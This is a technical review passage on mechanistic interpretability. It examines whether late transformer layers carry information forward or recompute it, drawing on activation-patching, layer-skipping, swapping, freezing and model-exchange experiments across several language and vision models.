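Later layers can carry information forward unchanged or write it again. When experimenters install a new value in the residual stream, later layers sometimes restore the old one almost at once, and sometimes leave the new one usable for ten layers or more. Small updates in late layers can't establish that those layers mostly carry information forward, because a layer that writes nothing in an ordinary run might write a great deal if the value were wrong. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) makes this usual assumption, inferring from the small size of late updates that the state is "mostly passed through the later layers".

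### A test of retention

Retention can be tested by installing a value at one layer and reading it at another, and varying the two layers separately. Let δ be the difference that a patch makes to the state. At any later layer, the difference between the patched and unpatched runs is

δ + the sum of the changes in the updates of the layers between

The skip connection carries all of δ forward to every later layer. If we read the value along one fixed direction and the difference between the two runs shrinks, some layer in between must have changed its output in response to the patch. A layer that writes the same vector in both runs leaves the difference unchanged, however large that vector is.

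Suppose the context sets a value to −1 in the target run and +1 in a donor run, and we copy the +1 into the target run. The table shows the value one layer later for three kinds of layer.

| What the next layer does | Target run | Donor run | Patched run | Remaining difference from target | Share of the gap between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 100% |
| adds the context's value again | −2 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
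| resets the value to the context's | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

The layer in the second row erases nothing, yet the patch now covers only half the gap, so a falling share doesn't always mean that the installed value is fading. The layer in the third row writes nothing in either undisturbed run, so it would look like pure storage from the size and direction of its update. Its effect on the patch shows that it can correct a wrong value, but not that it rewrites the value in every run.

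### Distance in a vision transformer

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) ran a test of this kind on ViT-B/16, a twelve-layer vision transformer that divides each image into 196 squares. Sanghavi trained a linear probe at every layer to estimate each square's distance from the camera. The test then swapped only the part of the state along the probe's direction between the two images in each of 20 pairs, and measured how far the estimates from probes at later layers moved towards the other image's distances.

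After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later, 40% after two layers and 18% after four. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi argues that the effect would stay near 100% if layers passively carried the information forward, and concludes that the model partly recomputes distance at each layer.

However, the prediction of 100% depends on all the probes reading the same direction. Each layer has its own probe, and layer 9's probe detects a change along layer 8's direction only as far as the two directions agree. If their cosine were 0.76 and the probes were otherwise equivalent, a value carried forward unchanged would appear as 76%. Comparing the probes' weights would give the correct passive prediction for each pair of layers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the decay comes from recomputation and how much from the change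 of probe.

Some recomputation is plausible, because the swap changes one dimension out of 768 and the others may still contain the original distance. Sanghavi's ablation doesn't rule this out. Removing the probe's direction raised its error by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction usually had almost no effect. But a linear probe gives the same estimate for every square once its direction is removed, so its error would rise even if other directions also held the distance. Sanghavi acknowledges that the probes don't show whether the model uses distance to classify images.

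### Edits that later layers undo

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) gives a clearer example of restoration. Its model, Othello-GPT, predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. The experimenters edited the state at layer 5 so that a probe read one disc as the opposite colour. At layer 6 the probe read the original colour again. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit at later layers.

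The moves remain in the input, so later layers can compute the board state from them again. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that repeated edits are necessary because several layers build the board state gradually and several use it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) proposes that later layers use information left over from earlier ones, or that the model repairs itself, as in the Hydra effect.

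*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found something similar in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over a series of steps. Probes can read the current step from the model's state. After the step value was edited at layer 6, the probes' readings returned almost to normal by the final blocks, although extreme edits left a lasting difference.

The need to repeat an edit at many layers doesn't by itself show that later layers undo it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish. They then replaced the last token's state with the one from a prompt with correct examples. In Qwen, replacing it at a single early layer had 1.4% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. In Llama, the figure was about −1.5%. But the last of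 those patches always produces the full effect on its own. The state copied in at the early layer may not have contained the task yet, in which case later layers had nothing to undo.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a measure with a simple passive prediction. They added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the resulting difference along the vector they had added. Skip connections alone would keep this difference constant. It decayed exponentially instead, so later layers must have written against the vector. (They also found that the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1, but this could happen just because the stream grows.)

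The information can outlast the vector, though. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. The logit lens, applied at the last token, gave the correct answer 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a related result for vectors trained to improve reasoning. Adding a vector at different layers gave similar performance, but the shift caused by an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. A probe along one of those later vectors could therefore miss a change that still affects the output.

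Hahami and colleagues also use the decay to explain why the model can't locate vectors added in late layers. This is hard to accept, because a vector added late has fewer layers in which to decay. Their other explanation, that too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, is more convincing.

### Installation and survival in Qwen3.6-27B

Mazaheri varied the patching and reading layers separately in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contains a table assigning letters to four languages, a passage in one of those languages, and an instruction to give the matching letter. He copied in the last token's state from a donor prompt with a passage in another language, then measured how strongly later states favoured the name of the donor passage's language. His readout, the Jacobian lens, resembles the logit lens but first applies an average linear approximation of the remaining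 layers.

He first read every patch at layers 46 to 51. By then, a value installed at layer 33 had vanished. About half the effect remained when the value was installed at layer 36, and nearly all of it remained when the value was installed at layer 39 or later.

However, a weak reading at a fixed late layer could mean either that the patch installed little or that the value faded before reaching that layer. A patch at layer 33 has to last at least 13 layers to be read, while a patch at layer 45 has to last only one. Mazaheri therefore also took a reading three to five layers after each patch, which mostly measures how much the patch installed. He reports that an earlier analysis, which did not separate installation from fading, had produced a spurious onset.

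The layer where a difference in the name's visibility peaks can also depend on the scale. Percentile rank is the share of the vocabulary that the language's name outranks, and log rank is minus the base-10 logarithm of the name's position in the ranking. With 248,320 tokens, moving from 20,000th place to 100th raises the percentile rank by 0.080, and moving from there to first adds only 0.0004. The log rank rises by 2.3 in the first move and 2.0 in the second. When Mazaheri compared a task that requires the language with one that doesn't, without any patching, changing only the scale moved the peak difference from layer 26 on percentile rank to layer 41 on log rank.

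The two sets of patching results look like this.

| Patched layer | Effect 3–5 layers later, log rank | Effect 3–5 layers later, percentile rank | Effect at layers 46–51, percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −0.02 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 36 | 0.44 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 39 | 1.91 | 0.014 | 0.087 |
| 42 | 1.60 | 0.023 | 0.088 |
| 45 | 1.06 | 0.097 | 0.089 |

Percentile effects read at different depths aren't comparable. If they were, the value installed at layer 39 would have grown more than sixfold by the late readout.

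The table also gives reason to doubt that values from layers 33 and 36 are lost in later layers. The patch at layer 33 had almost no effect even a few layers later, so there was little to lose. The patch at layer 36 initially had 23% as much effect as the patch at layer 39 on the log scale, or 53% on the percentile scale. At the late readout, it still had 52% as much effect as the layer 39 patch, so there is no sign that it lost proportionally more along the way.

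A simpler explanation is that the last token has not yet received the language at layer 33, and that attention moves it there later from the target's own passage, mainly at layer 39. Mazaheri found that patching only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of the effect, on the log scale, of patching the whole state. This explanation is also uncertain, because the lens could have missed an earlier form of the same information.

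### When a patch replaces the computation

Mazaheri also tested whether later layers use the installed language. He patched the last twelve tokens and made the model choose among the four letters. The target and donor prompts have different tables, so he looked for the letter that the target's table assigns to the donor's language. The model normally has to apply the target's table after the patch to give this answer.

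Patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect. At layers 39 and 42, the model chose the expected letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the average of the other two wrong letters. From layer 48 on, the effect was still positive, but accuracy on the original question had fallen from 92% to about 20%. Mazaheri concludes that patches this deep replace the late computation instead of giving it a new value to use.

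Low accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a perfect transfer of the donor's language would reduce accuracy on the original question to zero. The share of other wrong letters is more informative. Mazaheri's figures imply that it was about a tenth or less at layers 39 and 42, but between about a third and a half from layer 48, which supports his conclusion for Qwen.

The effect of a patch at layer 40 of gemma-4-31B, which he also describes as wholesale copying, looks more like a nearly complete transfer of the language than a copy of the donor's finished answer. Accuracy was 9% to 15%, but the expected letter made up about 65% to 74% of the answers. Copying the donor's answer would usually have given a different letter, since the two letters matched in only 8 of 60 pairs that he checked in Qwen.

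### Why an installed value might disappear

Mazaheri's preferred explanation for the weak early patches is that later layers derive the original language again from the passage. He lists three alternatives and doesn't claim to have ruled them out. The four explanations make different predictions.

- *Rewriting from context.* Attention fetches the original language from the passage. If the experimenter hides the passage from the patched token after the patch, the donor's language should survive.
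- *Overwriting.* A later layer replaces the value using only what is already at the token. Hiding the passage wouldn't help, but holding later updates at their values from the unpatched run would.
- *Attenuation.* No layer removes the value, but it becomes a smaller share of a growing stream, and normalisation shrinks it. The raw difference between the two runs would keep its length.
- *Mismatch.* The value doesn't fit the rest of the target run, so later layers fail to use it or put it into readable form. Copying more of the donor's run should help.

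Mazaheri did not run the test with the hidden passage. He patched the last twelve tokens of the passage, but this barely affected the answer position, probably because the rest of the passage still reveals the language. He takes the plateau from layer 39 as evidence of rewriting, since with gradual loss, survival would keep rising as fewer layers remain. But percentile rank flattens anyway once a name is near the top of the vocabulary, so the plateau is weak evidence.

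### A value that lasts

Shih and colleagues give a good example of retention. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they flipped this bit in the residual stream at the token where it was written, without changing the token itself.

The model then applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state for later computation and not just an answer. Under the first set of rules, blocking a single attention connection from the edited token in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The edited value therefore remained usable for about ten layers, even though the original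 token and all the moves were still in the context. The layers in between may have changed its form, but they did not restore the original bit.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a separate, lasting state, its effect should have remained after the subtraction. In two models and four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared when they subtracted the vector early. It remained only when they subtracted the vector late, at depths where unrelated vectors also began to change the answer. So the model seems to have depended on the carried vector for many layers.

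This is less clear evidence of passive carrying, because subtracting a vector that later layers had already partly erased would leave a remainder pointing in the opposite direction. Measuring how much of the vector remained just before the subtraction would show whether this erasure had happened. The vectors were also very large. In the main experiments, they were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the states for correct and scrambled examples.

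### Heads labelled as preserving or composing

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tries to identify storage without installing anything. At each generated token, it reduces each attention head's output to its length, which gives one series of numbers per head. For every pair of heads, it then computes the mutual information between their lengths at one token and their lengths at the next.

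The method counts this information towards *preservation* if each head's length provides it separately, and towards *composition* if it is available only from the two lengths together. In both cases, the information must remain available in the same way at the next token. On ten grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-8B-Base had more composing heads in the middle layers and more preserving heads in the early and late layers.

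"Preserved" here means from one generated token to the next, so the score doesn't measure whether information persists from one layer to the next. The score also doesn't depend on what the heads write. If a head copies "Mary" at one token and "John" at the next with equally long vectors, the length of its output doesn't change. Two heads can get a high preservation score because both write more during some parts of a solution and less during others, even if they write different information.

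The scores seem to predict which heads matter. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the most composing heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing random heads had a moderate effect, and removing the most preserving heads first had the least effect. But a head that contributes nothing would also be harmless to remove. The skip connection carries information past a head whether or not the head is removed, so this result doesn't show that the low-scoring heads preserve anything.

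### Storage in a separate stream

In an ordinary transformer, stored information and ongoing computation share one vector, which makes them hard to patch separately. The two-stream model in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* makes this easier because one stream mostly preserves early information through the middle layers. The main version has 16 blocks and 337 million parameters, and learns how much each block reads from and writes to each stream.

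For about half the model after the first block, 3% of the writing goes to the preserved stream and 6% of the reading comes from it. Replacing the stream at block 8 with its own state from just after the first block raised the loss on masked tokens by only 0.006 when done at visible tokens and 0.004 when done at masked ones. For comparison, the same model with a single ordinary residual stream has a loss about 0.066 higher.

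Later blocks needed the preserved early state, and it was specific to its token. Exchanging it between tokens of the same kind did more damage, and putting back each token's own early state removed 95% of that damage at masked tokens and 98% at visible ones. The intervening updates had therefore added almost nothing useful to it. These results are close to the passive prediction.

Meanwhile, the other stream accumulated information for predicting masked tokens. The experimenters hid a visible token that helped the model predict a masked one, then restored this stream at the masked token from the original run. This recovered 6% of the lost performance at block 1 and 89% at block 8. The late blocks then returned to the preserved stream. Using the preserved stream in place of both at visible tokens after block 12 raised the loss by 0.010, compared with 0.148 for the other stream.

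A larger model with one billion parameters went through the same stages. The pattern was weaker in matched models that predict the next token, as ordinary language models do. With three or four streams, the next-token models also kept one stream close to its early state, but they read it more in the middle blocks and it began to change sooner. With two streams, they read from that stream throughout. Diffusion models may have more use for separate storage, because they must keep the identities of visible tokens available while they build predictions at masked ones.

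*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez and Nazari, 2026) describes both ordinary transformers and multi-stream designs as systems that store and retrieve information across layers. This is a useful description of what the architectures allow, but a trained single-stream model may still mix storage with computation. The two-stream results don't show which late layers of a single-stream model, if any, leave stored information unchanged.

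## What happens when late layers are skipped, swapped or replaced?

When a language model skips one late layer, its top prediction usually stays the same on most tokens, but its probabilities shift and it can fail badly at arithmetic or code. Skipping a layer means passing its input on unchanged (hₗ₊₁ = hₗ) and running the rest of the model as usual, so it is the most direct test of whether the layer acts as an identity function.

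| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | passes the state on without the layer's update | later layers may change their output, and normalisation divides by a different length |
| Swap | runs layer l + 1 before layer l | both layers receive inputs they never had in training |
| Freeze | holds the state at some tokens fixed from layer l onwards | the later layers still run at all other tokens |
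| Exchange | attaches the late layers of a related model | the late layers receive a state from a model they weren't trained with |

A layer that does nothing would pass the first three tests, but active layers can pass some of them too. Suppose two neighbouring layers each add 1 to the logit difference, regardless of their input. Swapping them changes nothing, but skipping either one lowers the logit difference by 1. A swap therefore tests whether the layers' order matters, but provides little evidence about whether they are active.

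### Deletion, swapping and the four stages

Layer-skipping experiments began with residual image networks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated one from 2016 on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped each layer and swapped each pair of adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy, and most of the damage came from changes near the first and last layers. Skipping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Between the two ends, swapping layers did less damage than skipping them, which suggests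 that these layers contribute something but don't depend much on their exact order.

Lad and colleagues proposed that inference has four stages.

1. *Detokenization*: the early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. *Feature engineering*: the next layers build up features such as the meaning of a word in its context, without much progress towards a prediction.
3. *Prediction ensembling*: from about the middle, many components together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
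4. *Residual sharpening*: the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

The evidence for the last two stages comes partly from the weights of MLP neurons. Neurons whose output weights make a few tokens much more likely become common after the middle of the model and peak at about 85% of its depth. After that peak, neurons that make a few tokens less likely are more common. Lad and colleagues also ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half made the final prediction more concentrated, as expected if those layers sharpen it.

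This is a reasonable summary of average behaviour, but the weights can't establish that the last layers mostly suppress wrong or obsolete candidates, because they only show what a neuron would write if it were active. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

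### Late layers that matter only for the current token

Csordás and colleagues measured what a skip does to the rest of the model as well as to its output. They skipped a layer s in Llama 3.1 70B and calculated, for each later layer l,

‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

where uₗ is layer l's normal update and ūₗ is its update after the skip. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts, so that an occasional dependence would still count.

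Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often greatly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, yet it affected the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore seem to make updates that matter for the prediction but that other late layers barely use.

This independence arises partly because late updates are small. If a layer's update is 3% as long as the state, skipping it changes the next layer's input by only about 3%, and most layers would respond weakly to such a small change. Later layers could still amplify a small change into a large effect, but the experiment found little sign of that.

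In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. Skipping the last layer must have no effect, because a layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in a higher layer. But that can't explain why the effect drops near the middle, where about forty layers remain to carry the information forward.

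The logit lens gave a matching result. From about the same depth, the intermediate prediction moved steadily closer to the final one, and the two shared more and more of their five most likely tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probability distribution for the current token.

Replacing such a layer with the identity changes the output, so these layers are not passive storage. They don't carry out a long chain of reasoning either. If they did, each step would use the result of the one before, so removing an early step should change what the later layers write. Csordás and colleagues also found no shift towards later layers on harder maths problems or on questions that require combining more facts.

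This is good evidence against long chains of computation in the second half of the layers, but not against short ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, layer 18 of 32 adds two numbers, and later layers turn the sum into a month. The lack of long chains may also depend more on training than on architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on maths problems, the models used more of their depth for later steps.

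### Refinement can decide the answer

"Refining the distribution" can change which token comes first, because a change in a few logits can be enough. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) used a lens to find the layer at which the prediction for each token settles. The share of tokens that settled only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was over half in five of six models.

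In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each intermediate state before the final readout. In the first half of Pythia-6.9B, the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the token ranking, while in the second half the highest-ranked option kept changing. On a sentiment task, "positive" was on average the higher-ranked option right up to the last layer, whatever the final answer.

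Gupta and colleagues patched activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one. This supports the claim that the type of answer is fixed around the middle of the model. The experiment counted only which set the answer came from, so it doesn't show when the model chooses among the options. The evidence that it chooses late still comes from the lens.

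If the model really does choose between candidate answers in its late layers, then a layer that refines the distribution may do the part of the computation that separates a right answer from a wrong one. For example, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small raise the score of "Mary" when both names are already plausible.

### The effect of the residual design

Late layers in a transformer need not depend only weakly on each other. In *DepthBench*, Wang and colleagues repeated the skipping measurement on 32-layer models with different residual connections. They also swapped pairs of layers, including distant ones, and measured the relative change in loss. They counted only pairs in the last three quarters of the model, a wider range than the last third, because the earliest layers matter in nearly every design.

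| Design | Pairs where a skip changed the later update by over 45% | Pairs where a swap changed the loss by over 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Attention residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

Because all the models had the same training data and a similar size, the connections are the likely cause of the difference. Hyper-connections and attention residuals were also the designs that kept improving when Wang and colleagues made the models deeper and narrower, so the extra dependence seems useful. The exact ratios are less informative because they depend on the thresholds. Skipping a layer is also a slightly different intervention when a model has several streams, or when each layer can still read earlier outputs directly.

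The designs differed less when Wang and colleagues removed one layer and measured accuracy on simple science questions. The model with hyper-connections tolerated most late removals about as well as the standard one, even though its layers depend more on each other. Only the model with attention residuals was sensitive to removals across a wider range of layers, including the final ones. So how sensitive a model appears to a missing layer can depend on whether the experimenter measures its accuracy or its internal updates.

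### Facts that survive freezing

Freezing can show that a layer contributes nothing at one position even if it is active elsewhere. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the state at the name's tokens after a given layer into every later layer, while the rest of the prompt ran normally.

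Llama 3.1 8B still gave answers such as "German" when the state at the name was frozen after layer 4.6 of 32 on average, and Qwen3 8B did so after layer 8 of 36. The state was still necessary after that point, because replacing it with the state for a different person broke the answer in over 99% of cases. For these prompts, the later layers only had to keep the fact available at the name. Some of those layers still had to fetch the fact and write the answer at the last token, so the same layer can store information at one token while computing at another.

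Hochman and colleagues then looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name. They gave the excluded layers the states of another person, such as Bill Gates, so that those layers couldn't supply the right fact. The sets often skipped layers. For over 80% of prompts in both models, a search that could also use deeper layers found a different set that worked. In Llama, these alternative sets ended at layer 14 on average.

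When the excluded layers received the most recent correct state instead of one from another person, the alternative routes finished even later, at layer 18 on average. Layers 27 to 30 took part in 9% to 15% of these routes, up from 1% to 3%. Some late layers can evidently help to retrieve a fact that earlier layers normally retrieve. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses these deeper routes in an undisturbed run, so the results are evidence only of what the layers can do.

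### Does a layer that can be skipped do nothing?

Skipping a layer without harming performance doesn't show that the layer does nothing, partly because layers can be redundant. If two layers can retrieve the same fact, an experimenter can remove either one without losing the answer. Later components may also make up for the missing layer, which is called self-repair.

Skipping a late layer can leave accuracy unchanged even if the layer contributes a lot and no other layer compensates for its absence. Suppose the earlier layers leave the right answer 1 logit behind the top wrong answer, and two late layers each add 2 to the right answer's logit, whether or not the other is skipped. The right answer finishes 3 logits ahead. Skipping either layer alone leaves it 1 ahead, so accuracy doesn't change, but skipping both leaves it 1 behind.

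Neighbouring layers may share work that no single one of them has to do, and skipping several layers at once can reveal this. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA, a diffusion language model. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy when the removed layers were spaced apart, but only 40% when the selection could include consecutive layers. However, removing consecutive layers also gives the next remaining layer a less familiar input, so this result alone doesn't prove redundancy.

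The choice of task matters at least as much. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that models could lose most of their layers and still do nearly as well on tests that only compare the likelihoods of given answers. When the models had to generate an answer, the middle and deep layers were indispensable. Small errors can accumulate over a long answer. If a skip changes 1% of tokens, the chance that it changes none of 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Many changes are harmless, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) observed models get stuck in loops after losing one or two layers, rechecking the same cases.

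Accumulated errors don't fully explain the damage either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Summaries were mostly unaffected, but maths and coding scores fell sharply at particular layers. In Llama, removing some layers near the middle also reduced accuracy on questions like "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", which were scored only on the first token of the answer. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, removing layer 23 of 28 caused many more unbalanced parentheses in code, although this late layer would have seemed dispensable if only summaries had been tested.

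### Does a layer that can't be skipped compute the answer?

Removing a layer can make a model fail at a task even if the layer does nothing specific to that task. The first layer is the clearest example. Without it, a model fails at almost everything, but only because the first layer prepares the tokens for the other layers. The last layer may similarly prepare the state for the readout.

A late layer can also matter just by changing the model's confidence. Suppose two tokens are possible and the right one is 1 logit ahead before the last layer, with a probability of 73%. If the layer triples the lead, the probability rises to 95%. Skipping the layer then changes the output probabilities substantially, by 0.31 on the measure that Csordás and colleagues used, even though the top token is right either way. The layer could even triple the lead through the final normalisation alone, by shortening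 the state.

If skipping late layers changes the top token, those layers must have done more than multiply all the logits by the same positive number, since that would preserve their order. The layers may still have added only a general preference, for example for a certain format.

Damage can also make an answer harder to produce without destroying the information behind it. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero and asked it questions in nine languages. On a fixed set of questions, the share it answered correctly when it always chose the most likely next token fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share with at least one right answer in ten random samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. When the damaged model could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer produce it, the answer's first token had a median rank of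 3.5.

Wen and colleagues removed weights throughout the model, so their results aren't specific to late layers, but they show that a wrong answer after an intervention is weak evidence that the missing part held the knowledge. If the correct answer falls from first place to third, the missing part may still have done some computing, such as choosing among plausible answers.

A selective loss is more informative, because a general failure of formatting or scaling is unlikely to destroy arithmetic but leave summaries intact. Retraining also helps, since a model should relearn a simple adjustment quickly. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on GSM8K problems with answers from the original models. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original 79.3%. The remaining gap suggests that the removed layers did something harder to replace, though other models or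 longer training might close more of it.

### Exchanging the late layers of related models

Swapping layers between models avoids some of the damage of deletion because the model keeps a complete set of layers. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) combined layers from base models with layers from further-trained versions of those models. In the main comparison, which used Llama-3.1-8B, the swapped layers began at layer 19 of 32, so they included somewhat more than the last third of the model.

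Let U be the state that enters the late layers and L the late layers themselves, each from the base model B or its descendant D. Zhou located the first token where the two models disagreed and measured Y(U, L), the logit of the descendant's choice minus that of the base model's. Replacing the late layers has two effects, depending on which model supplies the earlier state:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

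Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

If both sets of late layers were identities, both effects would be zero. The difference Δ_D − Δ_B shows how much the new late layers depend on the earlier layers that were trained with them.

| Late layers replaced after | OpenMath2, on maths prompts | Average of five instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| the base model's state | +3.43 | +0.76 |
| the descendant's own state | +3.28 | +2.44 |
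| Difference | −0.15 | +1.68 |

The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on maths, pushed the output strongly towards that model's own choices even when they received a state from the base model. The late layers of the instruction-tuned models lost about two thirds of their effect in the same test.

The result for OpenMath2 could come from a fixed preference for a certain way of starting a solution, rather than from late layers that can solve maths problems by themselves. Such a preference would also work on any incoming state and give a difference near zero. The measured tokens are the first ones on which the models disagree, and these may often be matters of style. Replacing the late layers changed the instruction-tuned models' top token in about half of cases, but Zhou chose these positions because the models disagreed there, so the rate on ordinary tokens should be lower.

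Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model of each pair received the request in ordinary language and the other as an invented code. The code increased the late layers' dependence on the earlier layers of their own model by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and dependence rose in all six comparisons. The earlier layers may have learned to decode the request, in which case the base model's state would lack information that the late layers needed. The same output can therefore require different amounts of earlier computation, and testing the late layers only inside their own model wouldn't reveal this difference.

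### Readout is not confined to the late layers

Changes in how a model turns what it represents into an answer can originate before the late layers, as Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread*. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes on the internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference.

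To find what caused the change between training checkpoints, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In the two models with suitable checkpoints, the change came mainly from the weights of the early layers. He also swapped states between checkpoints at selected tokens. From the middle of the model on, swapping the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but swapping the states at the text's own tokens did not.

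The same models gave a different result on the truth of negated statements. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use it in their answers. Post-training fixed this, mainly by changing weights in the middle layers. Laubrock therefore rejects the idea that post-training affects only the final stages of processing. Late layers may still have to express the corrected answer.
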